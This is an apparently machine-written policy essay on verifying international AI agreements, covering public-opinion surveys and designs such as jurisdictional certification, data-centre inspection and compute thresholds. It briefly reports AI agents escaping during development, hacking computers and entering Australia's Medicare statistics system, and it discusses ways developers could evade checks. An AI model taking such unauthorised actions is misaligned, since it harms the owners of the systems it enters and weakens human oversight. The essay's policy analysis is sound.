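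The companies may have a legal defence. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release covers these incidents. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks someone else's computer is plainly acting in the real world. But these agents got there by accident, and it is debatable whether an accident counts as a test. If the defence succeeds, the EU could question the companies about every product they sell in Europe but would have no right to examine the stage of development at which the agents escaped.

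The US government could also object. Another export-control order like the one of June 2026 could shut out the Commission's evaluators, who would normally be foreign nationals. If the Commission demanded access to a model covered by such an order, the company would have to break either US or EU law. Even a threat of tariffs might be enough to slow the Commission down.

The inquiries could also discourage disclosure if companies that report incidents are usually investigated. The Commission could ask about these incidents because the companies had disclosed them. A competitor that had kept quiet about the same behaviour by its agents would have received no questions. A strict duty to report, with penalties for silence, would remove most of the advantage of keeping quiet, but regulators would need an independent way to discover what a company had left out. One such source is the victims of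 a hack, provided they notice it.

### Three months before Australia knew

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

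Australia is a close American ally and a founding member of the network of AI institutes, and in September it signed the call for control of frontier models. None of this gave it a right to be told what a company's agents had done. Evaluators in the network share methods and some test results, but they don't share warnings about agents' actions. OpenAI had the information, but for about three months Australia did not know there was anything to ask about.

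The example rule about testing before release would not have helped either, because the breach happened while OpenAI was still training and evaluating. An agreement that covered incidents during development would have to apply to companies' internal work at the stage when they are most secretive.

The Australian case can also be used to test the channel between Washington and Beijing. Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese health database instead. OpenAI would first have had to notice and tell the American government. Officials would then have had to decide that the incident was serious, although it exposed no patient records, and find someone in Beijing to tell. If this had taken three months, Chinese investigators might already have traced the intrusion to an American company and concluded that it was espionage. The American government would then have told them it was an accident, but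 it would have had every reason to say so whether or not it was true.

The slowest company to report therefore limits how quickly governments can warn each other over a hotline. For the September agreement to work, each state would need a domestic rule requiring developers to report escapes within hours or days, and an authority able to judge the reports. The two governments could write these rules without admitting inspectors, so fear of spies is a much weaker excuse for lacking such rules than for refusing inspections. That makes the lack of rules stronger evidence of unwillingness than a refusal of inspections would be. But the delay may have simpler causes, since the agreement is barely two months old and both governments are used to letting their companies keep such matters private.

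### Words and conduct

The American government acts more cooperatively than it speaks. The administration rejects global governance of AI, but it has agreed with China, its main rival, on an incident channel, and its Treasury secretary has offered to compare testing methods. This supports the idea that the administration objects more to international institutions than to outside commitments in general. However, it has not let a Chinese official test an American model or see a developer's records, and it has given no sign that it would.

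China's conduct is less ambitious than its speeches. It promotes the UN as the proper place to govern AI, but its only arrangements with the United States are bilateral, and it attached them to trade talks. These positions may be consistent, since a government can want a world body and also deal directly with the country whose models worry it most. Beijing has been no more willing than Washington to name who would take the other side's calls.

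Among allies, the obstacle was instead a lack of information. Australia, Japan and the European Commission had little difficulty running tests together, and governments seem to give up very little by sharing methods. But in June, Australia lacked information about a specific event at one company. Governments that trust one another can share what they know, but this doesn't help when a private developer hasn't told any of them what happened.

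The public record is too thin to support a judgment on some of the most important questions. If the incident channel has carried no messages, outsiders cannot tell whether there was nothing to report, officials chose not to report an incident, or nobody has set up the channel. It is also unclear whether the American government knew about the Medicare breach before Australia did. Either it knew and did not warn an ally, or it missed a serious incident at a leading American developer, even though it is supposed to alert Beijing to such incidents.

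## What surveys of the public and of experts show

Governments need support at home for any inspections they accept, so it matters whether their citizens would object. Pollsters have mostly asked easier questions, such as whom people trust to regulate AI and how strict the rules should be.

### Trust at home and abroad

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. IT-Online reports that the sample was 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus two American surveys of 3,605 and 5,023 adults. Pew did not survey people in China.

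*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country to regulate the use of AI, ranging from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives medians of 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

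People can trust both their own regulator and an outside one. About two-thirds or more of Germans trusted their own country to regulate AI and about seven in ten trusted the EU, so at least a third trusted both. In Greece, around four in ten trusted the EU, nearly twice as many as trusted Greece. People who doubt their own government may want outside oversight for that reason.

Trust between rivals is much lower. Only 13 per cent of Americans and 7 per cent of Japanese trusted China to regulate AI effectively, which suggests a Chinese certificate for a Chinese model would reassure few people in either country. But in all 25 countries, people who liked China were more likely to trust it on AI, so the answers partly reflect general views of China.

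Pew appears not to have repeated the 25-country question in 2026. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked only Americans how important it was for their country to lead in AI and whether it was ahead of China. In another Pew survey, of 5,119 American adults, 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In 2025, 47 per cent of Americans distrusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trust may have fallen, but people may also answer differently about "the government" than about "the United States". In international figures relayed by ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", against an average of 54 per cent.

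The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a larger study, with over 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* says the fieldwork took place between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 43 per cent of respondents thought existing regulation was adequate, and Jersey Finance's *Global Study* describes a public mandate for both national and international regulation. People apparently ask for both when they can, so such a study cannot show which they would give up if they had to choose.

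### When people have to choose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. They conducted it through online panels in December 2025. Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and answered the question "Which of these two proposals for regulating AI in [domain] do you prefer?"

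The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. This randomization let them measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

Across all seven countries, aiming at safety made a proposal 12.5 percentage points more likely to win. Government authority and international rules each added only about 3 points. The table shows the results by country, in percentage points, and whether each government signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models when it came out.

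| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Signed the September call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 | No |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 | No |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 | Yes |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 | No |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | No |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 | No |

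The American figure for international rules is too small to distinguish from zero. So are the safety figures for China and India, and the figures for government authority in India and South Africa.

People in the two leading AI powers were thus the least keen on international rules, but they were hardly hostile to them. The estimates imply that a government-run, safety-first international proposal would win about 54 per cent of its comparisons in China, against 58 per cent for the national version. In the United States both versions would win about 60 per cent. Indians had the most trust in their own country in Pew's survey but still preferred international rules in these comparisons, which shows how the two kinds of question differ.

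The preference for international rules also varied by subject. It was strongest for AI in warfare, at 5 points, but Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules in that area. The Chinese preference fits the theory that states guard military secrets most closely, although respondents were choosing between national and international rules and were probably not thinking about secrets.

Chinese respondents do not seem to dislike international institutions as such. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI, their average confidence in the international order was 5.7 on a scale of 1 to 7. People in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster, but it is not obvious which answer a cautious person would give, since their government publicly supports a UN role in AI.

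Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" national sovereignty. Those who agreed preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed, and so were more protective of sovereignty, had almost no preference between national and international rules.

The experiment is less relevant to verification than it may seem, because its introduction described the international option as "rules agreed internationally by many countries" without mentioning who would check compliance. A respondent could easily have chosen that option while assuming that each country would police its own companies.

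### Slowing down alone

Polls show that most Americans favour caution on AI, but the size of the majority depends on what they would have to give up. In September 2026, 86 per cent of adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, though the question did not mention China.

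Poll results vary more when the questions mention foreign competition. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development and two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026 most voters chose stricter rules over keeping America's lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*. But in a Politico poll that September, Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, though 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

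Wording probably explains part of the difference. "Careful" development and "stricter rules" sound sensible, and people can easily hope that they have no drawbacks. Slowing down is harder to support once the pollster has mentioned falling behind. The polls also took place months apart, so opinion may have changed between them.

These trade-offs are a poor guide to support for a treaty because they involve American restraint without Chinese restraint. An agreement would aim to slow or test both countries' models, and verification would be meant to assure Americans that China was doing its part. Someone who opposes slowing down alone could reasonably support it if China slowed down too. The polls may therefore understate support for a reciprocal agreement, though some respondents would doubt that China would keep its word.

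### Outside testers and Russian inspectors

The poll closest to the example rule about testing before release comes from the University of Maryland. In July and August 2025, researchers there asked 1,202 American adults from opt-in online panels about a proposal for mandatory testing. The government or an independent tester it had verified would run the tests, and an AI program that failed could not go into general use. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full wording.

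Respondents first read five arguments for the proposal and five against. A majority found each argument at least somewhat convincing, including those against, such as the warning that the tests would give federal bureaucrats too much power. Overall, 79 per cent then favoured the proposal, including 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats. This makes the finding more robust than most, because respondents had read the objections before answering.

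The proposal is stricter than the example rule because a program would have to pass a test, but it covers AI that makes decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical treatment. Respondents may therefore have been thinking more of a biased hiring program than of a model that could help with a cyberattack. The wording allows a foreign tester verified by the American government, but few respondents are likely to have imagined one.

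The same programme also asked about nuclear weapons inspections by a rival. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of Americans favoured arms control treaties with Russia that limit both countries' weapons and require "extensive inspections and information sharing". Support was almost equal among Democrats and Republicans. The national survey covered 2,509 adults in February 2026, when trust in Russia was low.

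Americans evidently do not object to foreign inspectors in principle, but Chinese inspectors at an AI company might not get the same level of support. Nuclear treaties are familiar, the weapons belong to the government, and respondents judged the limits and the inspections together. A private company with trade secrets could also campaign against the inspections, as the drug industry did against the biological weapons protocol.

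An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Someone who gave that answer might reject any agreement or might insist on inspectors, so the result does not show whether they would support verification.

### Specialists

The public can say what it would accept, but cannot be expected to know whether verification would work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China on what the risks are and how best to deal with each. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, but expresses hope for some unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries. It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at the 2026 World Economic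 Forum, but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Their view is informed but hardly disinterested, since a company risks little by supporting a slowdown if it expects other companies to prevent one.

Lundgren and Tallberg's data include 1,632 respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs. This group cared less about safety than other respondents did and more about government authority, but did not differ significantly in its preference between national and international rules. Its members are not AI experts, though they probably resemble the officials who would negotiate an agreement more than the average respondent does.

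Forecasts of an agreement need careful definitions. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 would count as an AI agreement, but it gives neither side a right to check anything. As an invented example, suppose an expert sees a 40 per cent chance of a binding agreement by 2030, and a 25 per cent chance that such an agreement would include inspections. A headline reporting the 40 per cent would be very misleading about the chance of an agreement with inspections, which is only 10 per cent. AI engineers also have no special knowledge of what legislatures or security services will permit, so a useful panel would include diplomats and former inspectors.

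### From opinion to policy

Public opinion did not decide which governments supported international verification. In five of the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, the public preferred international rules. Of those five, Germany and South Africa signed the September call when it came out, but Brazil, India and the United Kingdom did not, even though the preference was stronger in India than in Germany. Seven countries are too few to rule out a connection between public opinion and government support.

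Government policy and public opinion match even less well in the two leading powers. China's government promotes a world body, while its public leans towards national rules. The American government rejects global governance of AI, but its public has no clear preference about the level of regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' policies are systematically out of line with what citizens want. For the United States, this is convincing on safety. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations, yet the federal testing framework is still officially voluntary. The conclusion is weaker on international governance, because they compare policies partly with preferences pooled across seven countries. The experiment found no American majority for international rules, so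 Washington's refusal does not go against one.

Public concern may not put enough pressure on governments to join AI verification. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 per cent of Americans held that view and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better on the issue. Voters who see no better alternative have little reason to switch parties over AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concedes that concern does not necessarily change policy, but argues that expert warnings did lead to rapid political action, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. That declaration required very little of its 28 signatories, so it is weak evidence that warnings could persuade a government to admit inspectors.

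Neither the American nor the Chinese public appears to be demanding an agreement or to have a fixed view that would stop its government from accepting one. That leaves the decision largely to officials, and to companies and other organised groups with more at stake. This could change quickly if a government proposed real inspections and its opponents began to campaign against them.

### The question still to ask

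None of the questions described above concerned foreign inspection of a country's own AI developers. A direct question might read: "Suppose our country and China agreed that outsiders must test the most powerful AI models before release. Would you support or oppose letting Chinese inspectors check the records of our AI companies, if our inspectors could do the same in China?" The version for Chinese respondents would name the United States instead of China.

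An experiment could then change one detail at a time. The inspectors might come from the national regulator, the regulator with foreign observers, an international agency or the rival government. Some respondents would read that the other country had accepted the same checks, and others that it had refused. The inspectors might see only test records, or both the records and the model under managed access. As in the Maryland survey, respondents should read arguments from both sides before answering, including the risk of spying and the risk of undetected cheating.

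Such an experiment would not need a very large sample. With about 2,000 people per country, Lundgren and Tallberg could usually measure a feature's effect with a margin of error of 1.5 to 3 points. Testing four kinds of inspector instead of two options would widen that margin by roughly 40 per cent, but the experiment would still detect any large objection to foreign inspectors. Getting permission to ask the question in China might be harder than recruiting enough people.

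## Designs for an international body and the role each gives national regulators

Researchers have proposed most of the kinds of inspector that such a survey could ask about. Under some proposals, national regulators would oversee companies and an international agency would check the regulators. Others would send foreign inspectors into data centres, or use hardware and cryptography so that each side relies less on the other's officials. These proposals can show that an international body would work if governments wanted one, but they offer very little evidence that governments want one.

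### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan for relying on national regulators is jurisdictional certification, in which the international body certifies a state's regulatory system and leaves the state to regulate individual firms. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), modelled on ICAO, the FATF and the UN's shipping agency, to carry out the certification.

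The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators, and each member would pass laws to apply them. Trager and colleagues sketch a version that would require licences for large models (they suggest those trained with more than 10^24 computing operations), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training a model, a developer would describe its data, hardware and training methods to its national regulator. The developer or an outside tester would then assess the model's risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model. Data centres could not rent chips to unlicensed developers.

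IAIO staff would audit the state to see whether it had adopted the standards and could enforce them. They would probably also look at results, as FATF assessors do. A state that passed would receive a certificate.

Certified states would refuse to import products that involved AI from uncertified states, or to sell them chips. Members would impose these bans through their own laws, and the IAIO itself would not punish anyone. In a stricter version, the IAIO would certify a state only after it had written the bans into its law. Punishing a state that breaks a treaty usually takes political effort, and each government hopes that another will make it. Under the stricter version, the bans would apply by default, so governments would need to make that effort only to lift them.

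These penalties would probably work on a country with a small AI industry that wants to export. They would work much less well on the United States, because a country such as Japan that banned every product involving American AI would cut its own companies off from most of the best models. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, other states might drop their bans too. China has less to fear from the export ban, since the United States already refuses to sell it the most advanced chips. A promise to sell them would be a stronger incentive, but Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be only one of the conditions for receiving them.

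Under the example rule that outsiders must test a frontier model before release, the national authority would do almost everything. It would decide who counts as a qualified tester, read the report and punish a developer that skipped the test. Foreign auditors would see the state's laws, procedures and staff numbers, but not the model or the test results. The United States would fail such an audit today because its testing is officially voluntary. Trager and colleagues thought in 2023 that licensing, or something close to it, would probably emerge in the leading AI states within a few years, but so far this has only partly happened.

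Trager and colleagues leave oversight to national regulators to protect secrets. To judge whether a model is safe, an inspector may have to learn how the company trained it, and an international inspectorate would be an obvious target for spies. The national regulator would act as a "firewall" between the company and the IAIO. But writing the standards could also reveal secrets. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power, the IAIO would need to know in order to set a sensible threshold, and telling it might alert every competitor. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining why it was necessary, though they concede that this might persuade fewer people.

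A group of Chinese and Western scientists has backed a very similar design. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that governments register large models and training runs at home, and that access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. In Venice that September, they added that an international body should bring national AI safety authorities together and make sure each adopted minimum safeguards. Developers would answer to their own government, and the international body would check that government's work. Andrew Yao and other senior Chinese scientists took part, so the design is at least acceptable to some people whom the Chinese government listens to.

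### When the regulator protects the company

The obvious objection is that a state may shield its own companies. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency to a firm that inspects lifts and remarked that a notice saying the building's owner had inspected the lift might not have the same credibility. They use the remark to support letting smaller states ask the IAIO to monitor their companies directly. It applies even better to the United States and China, which would inspect their own companies under this design.

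Several of Trager and colleagues' suggestions would reduce the problem. The IAIO could keep a register of who owns advanced chips and where the chips are, and compare it with the projects each state reports. This would help expose a hidden data centre, but not a lenient test. States could also run their own checks on foreign regulators, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does. Those checks would catch more, but the United States and China could each use them to reject the other's certificates for political reasons. States might also make trade depend on direct monitoring of foreign companies. Trager and colleagues expect this to be controversial and admit it could make the IAIO's own certificate less valuable.

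The IAIO could also retest a random selection of models after release, when anyone can buy access to them. A large gap between its results and the original report would be good evidence that the national authority or its testers had been careless or dishonest. Retesting would come too late to stop the release, but the prospect of further retests would give the regulator more reason to be strict next time.

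The precedents that Trager and colleagues cite are encouraging but weak. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers rose enormously, but aircraft also became far safer in that time for reasons that had little to do with audits. Trager and colleagues also note that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but countries can comply with many of the recommendations by passing laws.

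The design also leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues expect to be harder to control. A government could therefore move a dangerous project into a defence laboratory without losing its certificate.

### Inspectors next to the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that many of the best technical tools for verification don't exist yet, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. No government can yet trust that a rival's chip accurately records what it computed, but an inspector in the building can count the chips, follow the cables and watch the staff. A government that refuses inspectors may therefore have to wait for an agreement until the technology exists.

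Scher and Thiergart wrote this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. A year later the institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, and would be the first members of its executive council.

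The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, since those would let developers do more with the same chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

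A rough calculation helps explain this low limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve half of that. Sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations (10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds), so a small private cluster could not easily break the ban. But it would pass 10^22 in about two weeks, so developers could ignore the approval rule using equipment they would be allowed to keep at home.

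National regulators would have a smaller role in this design than under certification. They would find chips, license facilities, escort inspectors and prosecute offenders, but the coalition would decide what was permitted. The United States and China would also keep checking each other independently, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty.

A milder agreement could copy the inspections without the ban. Under the example rule, inspectors monitoring the chips would know when a large training run had ended. They could then attend the test and confirm that the company later sold the same model. This would give foreigners much better evidence than a certificate provides, but it would also show them how a company uses its chips and perhaps how it trains its models.

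Both leading powers would probably object. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist. China might welcome the loss of the American lead, but the treaty lets people keep using existing models, and the strongest of those are American. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat worked in the dispute over audit files. However, China's AI laboratories are worth more to it than the New York listings at stake in that dispute, and Beijing could restrict trade in return.

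Governments outside the United States and China would object for their own reasons. France and India both want AI industries of their own, and neither is likely to welcome a limit that two foreign powers wrote and that most existing frontier models exceed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state, with sanctions if necessary.

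### Six layers of technical proof

A technical system could make each side less dependent on the other's regulators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into showing that declared computing followed the rules and showing that no large-scale computing went undeclared. Under the example rule, the first part means proving that the tested model is the one on sale and that the reported results are genuine. The second part means accounting for all the work in known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones.

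Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance, which they call layers. Each could in principle be enough on its own, and using them together would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the manufacturer | Easy to circumvent without more research |
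| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware | Easy to circumvent without more research |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work adds up to the total | Analysis needs a separate, trusted cluster of chips | Easy to circumvent without more research |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Usable with little preparation |
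| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Third parties cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

If each layer had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would catch it 95 per cent of the time, and the three that rely on people would catch it 78 per cent of the time on their own. The 40 per cent figure is invented, and the layers that rely on people are not very independent, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and would probably make it harder for foreign spies to recruit anyone.

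Reports from staff would also meet political resistance. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own state, but Chinese security officials would probably see an engineer who talked to foreign inspectors as a spy, and American officials might see one who talked to Chinese inspectors the same way. States would more easily accept a channel that ran through the national authority, but they could also suppress it much more easily.

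Harack and colleagues rely more on dedicated verification facilities, the jointly overseen data centres that Harack also proposes for state secrets. Inspectors would pick pieces of declared work at random, and the facility would rerun them and compare the results with the cryptographic fingerprints from the first run. The developer's secrets would never leave the guarded building. An article in Lawfare describes a cryptographic version, in which one side can confirm that the right code ran on the right data while seeing only the result.

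Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating. If 1 per cent of the declared pieces were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false piece (1 − 0.99^300). But a developer could break the example rule by testing one model and releasing another, a single false step that a sample of 300 from a million pieces would almost certainly miss. Comparing the fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the weights serving customers, at moments the developer could not predict, would work better for this rule. Even when a developer is honest, reruns can fail to match, because AI chips do not always produce identical results from the same work. Baker and colleagues suggest ways of controlling this.

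The estimates of readiness differ somewhat. Harack and colleagues base their estimate of a few years on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and they think existing hardware is enough for some agreements. Baker and colleagues say only that states could "eventually" have all six layers, once researchers have solved a long list of problems and tried hard to break the solutions. No government has yet made an effort on the scale either group has in mind.

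National regulators would make fewer judgments in this design, but they would still have to make companies install the equipment and punish those that tampered with it. States would shift much of their trust from officials to manufacturers. China would have good reason to doubt records from an American-designed chip, and the United States would doubt records from a Chinese one just as much. Devices that both sides had taken apart and approved would help, and engineers could fit some of them to existing chips.

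Baker and colleagues add that even perfect proof of compliance would not show that the rule itself makes the world safer.

| | Certification | Direct inspection | Technical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for national regulators | License, judge tests and enforce | Find chips, escort inspectors and prosecute | Require equipment and punish tampering |
| What foreigners see under the example rule | Laws, staff and procedures | Chips, how companies use them, and the test | Fingerprints, samples and a result |
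| When it could start | Once states agree on standards and pass laws | Soon, if governments admit inspectors | Layers that rely on people soon, hardware in a few years at best |
| Likely objector | United States, over international standards and mandatory licensing | United States and China, over secrets | Whichever side did not make the chips |

### The trouble with 10^26

Each of these designs at some point uses the amount of computing power to decide which models or facilities to check. This became harder to defend on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The UN Scientific Advisory Board had given 10^26 as its example of a reporting threshold,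 and South Korea uses the same number in its AI law.

According to IT之家, McCandlish also concluded that regulators could miss some very capable models if they relied on a threshold of 10^26 alone. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That belief is flattering to Anthropic, but the company deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would cover more of its own products.

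*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power. A reply noted that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. The disclosure is a bigger problem for compute thresholds than for inspections. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations is well below the old threshold but would still occupy about 5,000 H100s for three months. Inspectors could find a building that holds that many chips if the rule required them to look for it.

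Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year (an assumed rate), a tenfold reduction in the threshold would be out of date in about two years. After four years, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24, or some 320 H100s for three months. Trager and colleagues would still require a licence for that model, since their threshold is 10^24, but they would license only data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. A developer could therefore train it without permission and with no licensed operator to report it. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips, so their layers would not cover it. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms.

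Companies can also make a model more capable without a larger initial training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most frontier AI laws assumed capability came from scale in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. A regulator that counted only pretraining would miss the gains from longer reasoning.

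Regulators could instead measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure, with each promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

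Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead audit how each company divides its computing power. Companies would log every job and label it as capabilities research, work for customers or something else. In their illustration, slowing down means cutting the share for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent. They think a determined company could cheat the basic method, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Auditing shares avoids having to guess how much computing power makes a single model dangerous. But the auditor would need the company's internal records, and somebody would have to decide what counts as capabilities research.

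Outsiders can estimate computing power from buildings, chips and electricity. They would need the unfinished model to measure loss, and a company's logs to measure how it divides its computing. A verification scheme that tracked capability more closely would therefore require more access. National regulators already have legal authority over domestic companies, so they would get that access more easily than foreign inspectors.

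Kaplan's charts also include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has not released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The example rule, which is about testing before release, would not apply to any of them, even though the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

### A joint American and Chinese paper

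Each design has a different weakness, so it makes sense to combine them, as *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper turns broad goals into specific claims that can be checked, and describes three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Chinese and Western researchers are among its authors. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues, published it on 24 November.

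The three approaches could be combined to check compliance with the example rule. National authorities would oversee the testers, because machines cannot assess a tester's competence. Cryptographic proof would show that the test came before the release and used the same model. Infrastructure, such as monitored chips and a shared verification facility, would make it harder to train an undeclared model. If the United States and China could not yet agree on the infrastructure, they could begin with the other two and accept a larger risk of undeclared models.

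Shih and colleagues note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and talks with officials and companies. They also want research on verification that both sides can trust. Neither government is likely to install a device that only the other side's engineers have tested. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already identified verification mechanisms as one of the safer subjects for joint work.

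The same people wrote many of these studies, so the agreement among them is less impressive than it looks. Lennart Heim worked on both the certification plan and the six layers, Ben Harack worked on the certification plan and the Oxford report, and two others who worked on the certification plan also worked on the new American and Chinese paper. That paper's Chinese authors do broaden the agreement, as does *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote the article partly in response to British tests in which American companies' agents took 19 unauthorised actions. But even if Chinese scholars want proof of safety, their government may not let foreigners collect it.

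American companies have shown interest too. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Supporting research on these tools commits a company to very little, but it is a necessary step and can begin before there is a treaty.

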